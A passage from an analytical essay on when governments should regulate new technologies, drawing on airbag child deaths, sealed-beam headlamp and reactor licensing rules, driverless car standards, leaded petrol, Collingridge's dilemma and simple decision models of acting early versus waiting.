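Child deaths also fell, which supports the survey answers even though parents may say what they think they ought to. The best evidence is from cars of the 1995 model year, which had the older, forceful airbags. By NHTSA's count, passenger airbags in these cars killed 15 children in the year to August 1998, 7 in the following year and 4 in the year after that. In the winter of 1997–98, the agency began to allow switches to turn the airbag off for people at particular risk, and some owners had them fitted. But most of the fall probably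 came from children moving to the back seat.

The second fix was a weaker airbag. In March 1997 NHTSA temporarily let carmakers replace the unbelted barrier crash with a sled test, in which the car stops hard but does not hit anything. The deceleration builds up more gradually than against a wall, so the bag has more time to fill. Weaker bags were already in 84 per cent of 1998 models. Peak pressure in the inflator tests was 16 per cent lower than before, and pressure rose 30 per cent more slowly.

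| Model year | Children killed by passenger airbags, to January 2009 | Deaths per million vehicle-years |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 62 | 0.539 |
| 1996 | 37 | 0.330 |
| 1997 | 33 | 0.234 |
| 1998 | 9 | 0.065 |
| 2000 | 3 | 0.022 |
| 2003 | 1 | 0.012 |
| 2004 to 2008 | 0 | 0 |

The rate fell by 72 per cent between the 1997 and 1998 models. Parents whose cars were one model year apart can't have differed much in their habits, so most of that drop must be due to the redesigned airbags. With the new bags, children's overall risk of dying in the front seat in a frontal crash fell by about 45 per cent, and adults lost no measurable protection. The agency had called the sled test temporary because it feared that adults would lose protection.

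A permanent rule followed in May 2000. Hollowell, a former director of vehicle safety research at NHTSA, says the agency's work with carmakers, suppliers, insurers and universities helped make it possible. Carmakers now had to test with dummies of a one-year-old, a three-year-old, a six-year-old and a small woman, as well as the average man. To protect children, they could either fit sensors that kept the airbag from firing or show that it inflated gently enough to do little harm. The rule also brought back the unbelted barrier crash test but cut its speed to 25 miles an hour. Some safety groups sued to restore the old speed and lost.

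Carmakers began to phase in these advanced airbags in September 2003. By then the death rate among children was already 98 per cent below its peak, so tests with the new dummies can explain very little of the fall. The tests did make it harder to return to the old design. It is less clear whether the advanced airbags helped adults. In the first years of data, belted drivers were about 21 per cent more likely to die in a frontal crash with them than with the sled-tested kind, with a margin of error from 4 to 39 per cent.

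The episode made the agency more cautious. In 2004 the agency's head, Jeffrey Runge, gave the airbag deaths as one reason for phasing in side airbags slowly, Automotive Fleet reported.

### What engineers knew beforehand

The engineering record of the 1970s weakens one argument for waiting, that the government required airbags before anyone understood how they might kill. General Motors had already told a public meeting in 1969 about the child dummy that an airbag threw back with lethal force. In 1972 researchers tested a passenger airbag on small subjects in positions such as standing, kneeling and crouching near the dashboard. They concluded that the bag would injure the brain if the head was in its path and fatally damage the organs if the chest was. A Swedish team reported in 1974 that an airbag could kill a child within 10 to 15 centimetres of it and would violently throw a rear-facing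 infant seat resting on the dashboard.

General Motors' small fleet then had both kinds of accident. By the end of 1980 the company knew of 216 crashes in which its airbags had inflated. Two people who should have survived these crashes died: the doctor at the wheel and a one-month-old baby who was lying on the front seat and slid forward when the driver braked. In 1982 researchers identified 13 positions in which hard braking could leave a child near the dashboard. They fired airbags at anaesthetized animals in a range of these positions, causing severe injuries to the head, neck and torso.

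Nobody knew how often this would happen on the road, largely because of the years of delay. Two deaths in 216 crashes were too few to give a reliable rate. Coleman's trial, which Brock Adams's department cut short in 1977, would probably have supplied the missing evidence for adults, but evidence for children would have come slowly. At the rate for 1995 models, the worst year, airbags in the trial's 440,000 cars would have killed about one child every four years. The rate would have been higher around 1980, when observers found only 2 per cent of children aged one to four in restraints, but a few deaths could still have been mistaken for chance.

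Only millions of cars with airbags could have settled the matter quickly, and getting that many on the road required a rule. If every new car had had airbags from 1976, the pattern would probably have been clear by the end of the decade. But airbags would also have killed more children than they did in the 1990s, because many more children were riding unrestrained in the front seat.

The delay therefore explains the missing numbers, but it does not excuse the lack of a test with child dummies. By 1984 NHTSA had known of the danger for fifteen years, and General Motors had used a dummy the size of a three-year-old while developing its airbag. Child dummies were crude, and engineers had not agreed on where to place them, so a test in 1984 could not have measured a neck injury precisely. But it could have caught an airbag that threw a child across the car. The agency instead kept a test for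 unbelted adults, the people it most wanted to protect.

More time does not reveal every danger, either. By 2023 NHTSA knew of 24 deaths from airbags made by the Japanese supplier Takata, whose metal canisters burst and sprayed fragments at the people in front. The cars were about eleven years old on average. The airbag was a settled technology when Takata sold these, but a crash test of a new car could hardly have found a fault that developed with age.

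### Deaths from airbags and deaths from delay

A rough calculation supports Mashaw and Harfst's view that the delay may well have led to more deaths, though the answer depends heavily on what carmakers would have installed.

Adams's rule would have covered every new car from September 1983, and Dole's did so from September 1989. Suppose that every car built in those six years had had airbags. NHTSA's lowest forecast for 1984, with nobody wearing a belt, was 3,780 lives saved for each year's production of cars. It assumed that an airbag cuts the risk of death by 20 per cent. Researchers later measured a cut of 11 per cent, which lowers the estimate to about 2,100 lives for each year's production, or about 12,500 for all six.

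The passenger airbags in those cars would also have killed children. If carmakers had built 10 million of the cars a year and each had lasted twelve years, they would have accumulated 720 million vehicle-years. At the rate for 1995 models, the airbags would have killed about 390 children. The number might have been two or three times as high because so few children wore belts, but it would still have been far smaller than the number of people saved.

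This estimate's weak point is its assumption that carmakers would have chosen airbags. In 1981 they planned to put automatic belts in 99 per cent of their cars. NHTSA estimated that these belts would save 520 to 980 lives a year if 20 per cent of people used them, and 5,030 to 7,510 if 70 per cent did. Over six years of production, that comes to about 3,000 to 45,000 lives. The low end is more plausible for the detachable belts that most American companies planned to use, but even that is about ten times the number of people airbags are known to have killed.

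A comparison of totals also leaves out who gained and who lost. About 60 per cent of the people whom airbags had saved by 2009 were not wearing belts, and most of them could have protected themselves by putting one on. Nearly two-thirds of those killed by airbags were children, who had no say. The Mercatus Center argued that car buyers bear both the costs and the benefits of safety equipment and should be free to choose, with a switch to turn the airbag off. That reasoning is sound for an adult who drives alone, but much weaker for an infant whose parents, like most parents in 1996, believed that the front seat was safe.

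Leonard Evans, a traffic safety researcher who spent much of his career at General Motors, thinks delay is the wrong alternative to compare airbags with. On his website, Science Serving Society, he calculates that airbags reduced American road deaths by almost 5 per cent in 2003. He considers that worthwhile but small compared with what changes in drivers' behaviour could achieve, and he blames the philosophy behind the airbag for "a national disaster" in American traffic safety. That goes too far, because Dole's airbag rule helped to bring about the belt laws, but his criticism has some merit for the years before 1984. Cars already had belts, and NHTSA estimated that belt laws in every state would have saved between 5,920 and 7,510 lives a year if they had got 70 per cent of people to buckle up.

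## How an early rule can hold back a better design

NHTSA offered carmakers an alternative to its unbelted crash test within two years of stepping up its warnings about airbags, but other rules have stayed wrong for decades. The case for waiting depends on such delays, because an early rule would do little harm if governments could correct it as soon as it caused trouble.

Lock-in occurs when a worse design or rule persists because changing it has become costly. Showing that a safety rule caused it requires evidence that a better design was available and that the rule, rather than price or habit, prevented its adoption. Even then, the problem may be that regulators worded the rule badly or failed to revise a rule that was good at first, rather than that they wrote it too early.

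### How a rule can protect an old design

Every test assumes something about the product, so a safer design that doesn't fit the assumption can take more work to approve than a familiar one. American rules for water-cooled reactors limit the temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel to 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C) in an accident, because hotter tubes react quickly with steam and turn brittle. This limit can't be applied to a reactor whose fuel has no metal tubes. Its designers have to ask for an exemption and persuade the regulator that some other measurement serves the same purpose.

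Compliance costs also favour designs that have already passed. Suppose a new headlamp would save a carmaker $5 a car, but testing and certifying it would cost $10 million. The carmaker would have to sell two million cars to recover that money. The old lamp cost just as much to certify, but the carmaker can keep using it without paying for certification again.

Companies that already comply may then defend the rule because it costs their rivals more. Dickinson gives the example of a 2024 Mississippi law that requires social media platforms to verify users' ages. Small platforms found this impossible or too expensive, and one of them, Bluesky, stopped operating in the state. The example shows that a rule can favour large companies, but not that those companies asked for it. Established companies sometimes oppose regulation, as carmakers did when they fought the airbag rule for two decades.

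The influence of training is harder to separate from good sense. Engineers who have worked on one design for thirty years know how it fails, and they sit on the committees that write technical standards. A regulator's staff can review their fiftieth water-cooled reactor much faster than their first gas-cooled one. Their caution about the unfamiliar design may be prejudice, or it may be reasonable because nobody knows its faults yet.

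Finally, the agency may take years to amend the rule. It usually has to publish a proposal, invite comments, respond to them, estimate costs and benefits, and defend the result if somebody sues. An agency with a small staff tends to put a danger that is killing people ahead of a device that nobody is selling. The rule itself may be keeping the device off the market, and then few companies will press for a change.

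### Whether American rulemaking has slowed

Dickinson's claim that rulemaking has ossified draws on a 1992 article by the law professor Thomas McGarity, and scholars still dispute the claim. In 2012 Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested it by measuring how many regulations federal agencies issued between 1950 and 1990 and how quickly. They found little sign of a serious or widespread slowdown. Richard Pierce replied that ossification is real but mainly affects important, contested rules, which are too few to show up in a count of all rules. In 2013 Cary Coglianese, another law professor, testified to a Senate subcommittee that the data did not support the most-cited example of ossification, NHTSA's supposed shift from making rules to ordering recalls.

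That example came from an earlier book by Mashaw and Harfst, who stand by it. They object that figures from different agencies are hard to compare and that nobody has said how many rules a healthy agency would make. In their account, NHTSA's rulemaking had mostly stopped by the mid-1980s and picked up again only around 2000. After that, the agency largely required devices that carmakers were already installing, such as electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid.

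Both sides could be right, because an agency can issue as many rules as before while avoiding the ones that matter most. A rule that requires a popular device counts as much in the statistics as one that forces carmakers to invent something, but it meets far less resistance.

Recent events at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, suggest that political priorities affect the pace of rulemaking at least as much as procedure does. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to rewrite its rules and speed up licensing. On 2 April 2026 the commission proposed letting applicants use test data from government demonstration reactors. It had the final rule ready by 22 October, after 136 sets of comments, according to its statement *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test Data* (2026). The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA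 Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules* lists eight proposals with comment periods in July and August alone.

When a regulator changes rules quickly, outsiders have less time to find mistakes. In September the commission proposed a broad overhaul of its reactor rules, including those on earthquake design, control-room staffing and defect reporting. The public had 30 days to comment, as ISSSource reported in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026).

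### Sealed-beam headlamps

In the 1930s a typical American headlamp had a replaceable bulb in front of a metal reflector, with a separate glass lens. Water and dirt got in and the reflector tarnished, so the lamp could grow dim after a few years. The sealed beam solved this by putting the filament, reflector and lens in a single airtight glass unit. When the filament burned out, the driver replaced the whole unit and got a clean reflector too.

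State officials and the industry settled on one version for the 1940 model year, with two round lamps, each seven inches across. State laws allowed no other system. This was a strict design standard, and at first it worked well. Drivers got lamps that stayed bright, and any garage could stock the one size that fitted every new car.

The sealed-beam rule became a problem as lamps improved. States began to accept four smaller round lamps in 1957. The federal government took over regulation in 1968 with Standard 108, which kept the sealed beam, and allowed rectangular lamps in the mid-1970s. But European carmakers had been using replaceable halogen bulbs since the 1960s. In these bulbs, a trace of iodine or bromine carries evaporated tungsten back to the filament, so the glass stays clear and the filament can run hotter. From 1967 Citroën sold its DS with lamps that turned with the steering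 behind a glass cover, but the American version had fixed lamps and no cover.

Ford petitioned for a change in 1981, partly because lamps shaped to fit the car's body would reduce drag and save fuel. NHTSA agreed in 1983, and the 1984 Lincoln Continental Mark VII became the first new American car in more than forty years with replaceable headlamp bulbs. But many of the new lamps had plastic lenses that clouded with age, which brought back the gradual dimming that the sealed beam had fixed.

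The wait for adaptive beams was almost as long. A camera behind the windscreen finds other vehicles, and the headlamp dims only the parts of its beam that would dazzle their drivers, leaving the rest of the road brightly lit. Carmakers began selling these lamps in Europe around 2010. But an adaptive beam did not fit Standard 108, which provided only for a lower beam and an upper beam, each with fixed brightness limits at particular angles.

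Toyota asked NHTSA to allow adaptive beams in 2013. The agency published a proposal in 2018, Congress ordered it in November 2021 to finish, and the final rule came out in February 2022. The rule included a new track test that measures how much light reaches the position of another driver's eyes. For an oncoming driver, the limit is 3.1 lux at 15 to 30 metres and falls to 0.3 lux beyond 120 metres. Because this test differed from the European one, carmakers could not just switch on the lamps they already sold abroad. In 2024, Rivian became the first carmaker to sell cars that complied.

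The headlamp rule held back better designs because it specified a particular construction, so every improvement needed an amendment, and it had no sunset clause or planned review to make anybody reconsider it. The delay did not come from regulating too early. By 1940 Americans had been driving for more than forty years, the car's layout was settled, and officials understood the danger they were trying to reduce. They could have required that a lamp still give a certain amount of light after several years of use, which would have allowed the sealed beam in 1940 and a well-made halogen lamp in the 1960s.

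But better wording would not have solved everything. The brightness limits that kept out adaptive beams were a performance standard, yet they were still written for headlamps with two fixed patterns. Nobody in 1968 could reasonably have planned for a headlamp with a camera. The nine years between Toyota's petition and the final rule are harder to excuse. NHTSA did have a real danger to weigh, since an adaptive beam that fails to detect a motorcycle will dazzle its rider, but evidence on that danger had been available from European roads for most of those years.

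### Reactor rules written for water

Most of the world's power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the fuel and to slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. American licensing rules fit this type best. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Unveils First New Reactor Licensing Process in Decades to Speed Deployment* (2026) traces these rules to Part 50, which the Atomic Energy Commission issued in 1956 and which the NRC describes as built around light-water technology.

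Part 50 is a less clear case of premature regulation than its date suggests. It came before the first full-scale American nuclear power station started up in December 1957, but the early version dealt largely with procedure, such as what an applicant had to submit and how to get a construction permit and then an operating licence. Most of the detailed requirements for water reactors came in the 1970s. The commission adopted general design criteria for water-cooled plants in 1971 and the limit on the temperature of fuel tubes a few years later. By then utilities had ordered dozens of water reactors.

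Safety rules therefore can't explain why water-cooled reactors became dominant. The US Navy chose one for its first nuclear submarine, which went to sea in 1955, and the first full-scale US nuclear power station used a design from the same programme. In the 1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold water-cooled reactors at fixed prices, often at a loss, to establish a market. The economist Robin Cowan argued in 1990 that this head start locked the industry into the design, because companies learned more about it with every plant they built and learned nothing about the alternatives.

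The rules did not forbid those alternatives either. In 1968 the Atomic Energy Commission gave a construction permit to Fort St. Vrain in Colorado, a reactor cooled by helium gas. Water kept leaking into the helium system, the plant was out of action for much of its life, and its owner closed it in 1989. That record was enough to put other utilities off buying a similar reactor, even without a regulation.

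Overregulation and lawsuits don't explain which kind of reactor Americans built, because water reactors faced the same regulators and courts as other designs. They may explain why Americans built so few reactors after the 1970s. The R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, by Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer, blames both for ending the prospect of cheap nuclear power, following J. Storrs Hall's book *Where Is My Flying Car?*.

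The rules became an obstacle when companies returned to designs other than large light-water reactors. In 1989 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) created Part 52, which let a developer apply for construction and operation together. But Part 52 and the older Part 50 both remained largely tailored to large light-water plants, as Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) explains. Developers of many newer designs had to apply for exemptions from requirements about water systems that their reactors didn't have.

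In 2019 Congress told the NRC to write a framework for any type of reactor by the end of 2027. The commission finished more than a year early, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). The framework, called Part 53, came out in March 2026 and took effect on 29 April. It sets safety standards that do not name a technology, relies more on each applicant's risk analysis, and lets security requirements vary with the danger. Part 53 is optional, and Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors* advises developers to compare it with the two older routes, which remain open.

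Nucleation Capital's *NRC Unveils Final Part 53* cites a 2023 analysis that estimated an earlier draft of the rule would save industry and the agency $53.6 million to $68.2 million for a single applicant. This is a forecast, and Nucleation Capital invests in nuclear companies, but it gives some idea of what a poor fit between rule and design may cost.

The best recent evidence on the old rules is a construction permit granted without Part 53. In November 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) allowed Dow and the reactor company X-energy to build four gas-cooled reactors in Texas. The companies had applied in March 2025, more than a year before anyone could apply under Part 53, and the NRC kept to an 18-month schedule. World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026) reports that the permit was the first in the US for a high-temperature gas-cooled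 reactor in nearly 60 years. The NRC's *NRC Issues First Construction Permit in Nearly 60 Years* (2026) reports that it was the third construction permit for an advanced reactor that year.

The rules for water-cooled reactors fit so badly because of the fuel. Each grain of uranium has a coating that holds in radioactive material at very high temperatures and serves much of the purpose of a containment building. X-energy expects this to justify an emergency planning zone of 400 metres around the plant, compared with the 10 miles a conventional reactor needs. If that is correct, the standard zone would cover about 1,600 times the necessary area.

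NRC staff reviewed the Texas design with a method for analysing risk that does not assume a particular type of reactor. So within the older framework, regulators could do much of what Part 53 is meant to do, once they had suitable guidance and a serious applicant. The companies have a permit but will need a separate licence to load fuel or run the reactors, and Dow has not decided whether to build.

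The parts of Part 50 that cause trouble were written after the light-water reactor had become the dominant design, so Part 50 was not premature in the way its date suggests. Those parts are useful to anyone building a light-water reactor. The NRC failed to revise them for decades, but for much of that time hardly anyone was asking to build another kind, and rules written in 1990 for a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor might not have fitted the real one any better.

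### Cars without a driver

American vehicle standards assume that somebody is driving. The brake standard requires a foot pedal, for example, and others specify what a driver must see in the mirrors, how much of the windscreen the wipers must clear, and which controls must be within reach.

The standards still allow a company to run a driverless car with a steering wheel, pedals and mirrors that nobody uses. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, built its service on such cars. The standards obstruct cars designed without controls, in which passengers might face each other. That is a smaller loss than delaying automated driving itself, although the unused controls cost money.

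NHTSA has known about the problem since at least March 2016, when the Volpe Center, the Department of Transportation's research centre, reviewed the standards and found few barriers for automated cars of conventional design but many for unconventional ones. In 2022 the agency amended its crash protection standards so that a front seat with no controls counts as a passenger seat. It left most of the other references to a driver in place.

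In the meantime, a company could ask for an exemption. General Motors did so in January 2018 for a car with no steering wheel or pedals, and withdrew the request in 2020 without a decision. It tried again in 2022 with a purpose-built vehicle. After one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, it gave up that attempt in 2024 and then closed its robotaxi business. The agency was slow, but a quick approval might have put more of the company's cars on the road before their faults were discovered.

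Zoox, which belongs to Amazon, received an exemption in July 2026. Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026) describes it as the first commercial exemption for a driverless car, although in 2020 NHTSA had exempted a slow delivery vehicle that carried no people. Funk's Associated Press article, *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026), reports that Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles over two years. Amazon eventually hopes to build 10,000 a year. An exemption on this scale lets a company test its design, but it covers too few vehicles to support a factory.

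A rule locks in a design only if companies expect the regulator to enforce it. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and Tesla certified its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or outside mirrors, without asking for an exemption. NHTSA opened an inquiry in September 2026, the same week that Tesla began carrying passengers in the car in Austin. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *美国无方向盘无踏板自动驾驶车辆联邦法规即将落地* (2026) that Tesla's reply was due by 30 October and that nothing more had emerged by early December. By then the service had reached Dallas, and Miami was due to follow on 10 December.

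NHTSA is now working to change the rules. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, answered "absolutely" in July when asked whether the agency would consider ending steering wheel requirements for driverless cars, according to Claims Journal's *US to Explore Allowing Driverless Cars Without Steering Wheels* (2026). As of 3 December, NHTSA had proposed amendments to six standards and Morrison was promising final rules soon, but IT之家 notes that the existing standards remain in force until then.

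Removing the references to a driver leaves a gap, because no federal standard tests whether a car can drive itself. NHTSA is developing the first such standard with an industry group linked to SAE International, the engineers' society, but it is removing the old requirements before the new test is ready. The test would put cars through traffic scenes with movable vehicles and pedestrians, and the agency has tried some at intersections.

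Frazier and Thierer think delay has already led to many deaths. They note that two bills to set a national framework for driverless cars, the SELF DRIVE Act and the AV START Act, failed after 2017, and that more than 278,000 people died on American roads from 2018 to 2024. They accept that the bills would not have prevented all those deaths. House members have revived the effort, but no such law has passed.

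By a rough calculation, the bills would have directly prevented very few of these deaths. The House version would have raised each manufacturer's limit on exemptions in stages, from 2,500 vehicles a year to 100,000. If 100,000 robotaxis each drove 50,000 miles a year, they would cover 5 billion miles. American traffic kills about 60 people over that distance, so even a fleet that never killed anyone would have saved only about 60 lives a year. Early deployment might have saved more in the long run by speeding up the technology's development. But in 2018 the main obstacle for companies was software that could not yet drive well enough, which changing the mirror standard would not have fixed.

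NHTSA erred by leaving most of the standards unchanged for about a decade after its own department had listed the problems. The standards were neither premature nor carelessly worded. Every car had a driver when the government wrote the first of them in the late 1960s, and a test of what a driver can see has to mention the driver.

### Designs that stick without a rule

Markets can lock in a design without a regulator. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard, which reached the market on Remington typewriters in the 1870s. The economist Paul David argued in 1985 that it survived because typists learned the layout that employers had, while employers bought the layout that typists knew. August Dvorak and a colleague patented a rival layout in 1936 that put the most common letters under the strongest fingers. Hardly anyone switched to it, even though, in US Navy experiments from the 1940s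 that David cited, the extra speed repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found serious flaws in the Navy's comparison and evidence that Dvorak, then a naval officer, had probably been involved in it. They preferred a 1956 government study in which ten typists needed more than 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on Dvorak's keyboard. When these typists and a group of QWERTY typists then had further training, the QWERTY group improved more. Other research put the Dvorak keyboard's advantage at between 2 and 6 per cent.

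Liebowitz and Margolis make the stronger case about keyboards. An advantage of a few per cent may not justify a month of retraining, so typists who stayed with QWERTY may have chosen sensibly. But David's account of how training and equipment reinforce each other does not depend on Dvorak's keyboard being much better, and it applies equally to engineers who have learned one kind of reactor. The dispute does show how easily people assume that the losing design was superior. Critics of regulation who say that a rule kept out a better product likewise need evidence that it was better.

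Leaded petrol did far more harm than an awkward keyboard layout. In early engines, part of the fuel often exploded before the flame reached it. This problem, called knock, limited how far designers could compress the mixture to get more power. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, a researcher at General Motors, found that a small amount of tetraethyl lead prevented knock, and filling stations began selling leaded petrol in 1923. Midgley's colleagues knew that alcohol also worked, but it had to make up a much larger share of the fuel, and nobody could patent it.

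Lead was a known poison, and in October 1924 five workers died after exposure to the lead additive for petrol at a refinery in New Jersey. The manufacturer suspended sales while a committee appointed by the Surgeon General investigated. In January 1926, after examining about 250 men, the committee found no good grounds for a ban. But it warned that longer exposure might still cause harm and asked the government to keep studying the effects. The government left that work to the industry, which paid for nearly all the research on leaded petrol for the next forty years.

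By the end of the 1930s most American petrol contained lead. Carmakers designed engines with higher compression to take advantage of it, and refiners built their plants around it, so moving away from lead became more expensive each year. No safety rule required any of this. A 1926 requirement to measure lead in city dwellers' blood and report the results would not have specified any engine or fuel.

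The lock-in began to break only when the pollution limits of the 1970s brought in catalytic converters and, with them, unleaded petrol. Between 1976 and 1980, as the use of lead in petrol fell by about half, the average lead level in Americans' blood fell by 37 per cent. The United States banned leaded petrol for ordinary cars in 1996, when it had been on the market for 73 years, compared with the 43 years that sealed-beam headlamps were compulsory.

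## When to write a rule, and how to keep it open to change

A government deciding when to act can make two mistakes. It can write a bad rule that is hard to remove, like the law that protected sealed-beam headlamps, or it can let a harmful product spread until the product is hard to remove, like leaded petrol, which lasted without a law to protect it. The case for waiting concentrates on bad rules. It addresses harmful products in its fifth premise, that the harm done while waiting is small or repairable.

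Nobody can undo a death on the road, so the argument for waiting to write a rule holds only if the harm done in the meantime is small compared with the harm a mistaken rule would do. Both harms vary a great deal from one technology to another.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the best-known account of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Genus and Stirling quote his summary in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Early on, when people can still control a technology, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it. By the time the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow".

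According to Croy (1996) in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, Collingridge's main example was the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but nobody could have foreseen air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Later generations could see these problems but found them very hard to address.

The example is weaker than it looks, because nobody could have worried about leaded petrol in 1908, before it was invented. An old technology can develop new dangers, and the time to act on this one was the mid-1920s, when people already knew a good deal about the danger and few engines depended on the additive.

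The dilemma also suggests that knowledge comes with time. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains the dilemma's reasoning that a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and build their lives around it. That was true of Takata's airbags, which became dangerous with age, but much less true of ordinary crash injuries, which police officers could have recorded decades before anyone asked them to.

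Collingridge thought people should prefer decisions that are easy to correct, where they can find a mistake quickly and cheaply and it does little damage before they fix it. He did not conclude that governments should wait, and he had no faith in better forecasting. In practice, his approach favours many small units over a few large ones, and low fixed costs when nobody knows how hard a choice would be to undo. He distrusted projects with long lead times, huge units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure, and his cases included nuclear power and the Space Shuttle.

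He also wanted people to keep monitoring a technology after it had become established, but he doubted that its own experts would do this well. Their monitoring can make an error last longer. Genus and Stirling mention the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure.

Croy objects that making a technology easy to correct costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. Collingridge had ruled out that kind of prediction. Croy thinks knowledge comes in degrees. In 1990, people could forecast the effects of an electric car far better than anyone in 1908 could forecast those of the car. Where people know very little, he recommends pursuing several designs at once and making sure that some are easy to change.

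Croy is right that following the advice takes some prediction, but a regulator choosing between two rules may not need much. Anyone in 1904 could have seen, without forecasting how cars would develop, that requiring good brakes would be more workable than requiring a particular kind of brake.

### What waiting is worth

Economists use the term "option value" for what someone gains by postponing a choice that is hard to reverse until more is known, and they have a way to put a price on it.

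Suppose a rule costs 10 to introduce, and that money can't be recovered. The rule is equally likely to prevent harm worth 30 or to prevent nothing, so introducing it now is worth 15 − 10 = 5 on average. If a year of research would show which case is true, the government could wait and pay the 10 only if the rule would prevent the harm. Waiting is then worth (30 − 10) / 2 = 10 on average, minus the expected harm from the delay. It is the better choice as long as that harm is less than 5.

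*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how companies should adopt AI, applies the same reasoning to investment. A firm that couldn't recover its investment should generally want more than a small expected profit before it commits. The study distinguishes waiting from running a pilot, in which the firm spends a limited amount to learn something. Waiting keeps the firm's choices open but teaches it nothing about its own operations. A government that postpones a rule without paying anyone to collect accident data is in much the same position.

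The study also repeats a warning that not every delay is a real option. The person waiting must have a credible right to act later, a limit on what they can lose in the meantime, and a real decision to make when the time comes. A regulator may lack the first two, because an industry may be too powerful to regulate by the time the evidence is in, and some harms have no obvious limit.

Option value can favor acting early as well as waiting, because a harm can be as hard to reverse as a rule. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, so a government that waits to cut emissions is also making a lasting choice. According to the climate chapter of *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be best if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly. If they learn slowly and the climate could pass a tipping point quickly,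 it is worth paying extra to act early.

### A small model

The choice depends on four quantities. Let *H* be the harm a suitable rule would prevent during the waiting period, *c* the cost of complying with a rule, *K* the cost of replacing a wrong rule, and *p* the chance that the early rule fits the technology.

If the early rule fits, it prevents *H*. Manufacturers have to pay *c*, but they would have paid it anyway once a later rule arrived, so it makes no difference to the comparison. If the early rule doesn't fit, it prevents nothing, manufacturers have wasted *c*, and somebody has to pay *K* to replace it. Acting early is better when

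*pH* > (1 − *p*)(*c* + *K*)

which is the same as saying that *p* must exceed (*c* + *K*) / (*H* + *c* + *K*).

| Harm while waiting (*H*) | Cost of complying (*c*) | Cost of replacing a wrong rule (*K*) | *p* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 8 | 0.50 |
| 90 | 2 | 8 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 0.23 |

When the harm is moderate and the rule is hard to replace, the regulator should act only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. When the harm is nine times as large, a one-in-ten chance of being right is enough. Cutting the cost of replacing a wrong rule, *K*, from 8 to 1 lowers the required chance as much as raising the harm, *H*, from 10 to about 33 would. Even if *K* were 0, with *H* at 10, the chance of being right, *p*, would have to exceed 0.17, because manufacturers would still have wasted the cost of complying with a wrong rule.

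It makes sense to estimate *p* for each requirement separately. In 1970 the frontal crash test in the airbag rule had a fair chance of fitting what engineers could build, while the rollover test had very little. A single estimate for the whole rule would have hidden this difference.

The model assumes that a wrong rule is merely useless, but the airbag rule's unbelted crash test encouraged a design that killed children. If a wrong rule does harm worth 5, the required chance in the first row rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The model also assumes that the government will know the right rule by the end of the waiting period, but it may have learned nothing by then.

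A rule can also steer the design, so *p* depends on the rule as well as the technology. Someone looking only at American cars would have thought the sealed-beam rule a perfect fit, because manufacturers could not sell any other kind of headlamp. A technology-forcing rule can instead lead manufacturers to develop the device that makes the rule workable.

Finally, the formula stops being useful when *H* is enormous. If the possible harm includes the end of humanity, almost any rule with a slight chance of working passes the test, even a foolish one. The argument then has to be about how likely the harm is and whether the rule would prevent it.

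### Slowing adoption while people learn

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) uses a fuller model to study the related question of how fast a society should adopt a powerful technology that may turn out to be dangerous.

In their model, every sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new one may or may not have a disaster in store. If the disaster happens, some sectors will be unable to switch back, and the damage will be larger the more capable the technology has become. A sector should switch only when

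gain this year > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × loss from being stuck

Here *μ* is the current estimate of the chance that a disaster is coming at all, *λ* is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if it is coming, and *η* is the chance that the sector can't go back.

As years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that none will come. In the worked example, *μ*, the believed probability that a disaster is coming, starts at 20 per cent. If there is a disaster, it arrives after 20 years on average. By the model's formula, *μ* falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster and 3 per cent after 40. In the model, the best path is to adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up later. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8 per cent.

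The better technology spreads more slowly in the example partly because the damage grows along with the technology's abilities. At the example's discount rate of 4 per cent, a yearly loss that grows at 2.6 per cent has a present value of about 71 times the first year's loss, while one that grows at 3.8 per cent has a present value of 500 times. Much of the difference between 40 and 60 years comes from choosing a growth rate so close to the discount rate, so the figures are better read as an illustration than as a timetable.

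In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private firms adopt a new technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Taxes set separately for each sector could correct this. A cruder policy would also be better than doing nothing. It would let firms choose freely where the possible harm is low and bar the technology from the most dangerous uses until a set date. The government would start with restrictions and relax them as evidence builds up, whereas defenders of waiting recommend the reverse.

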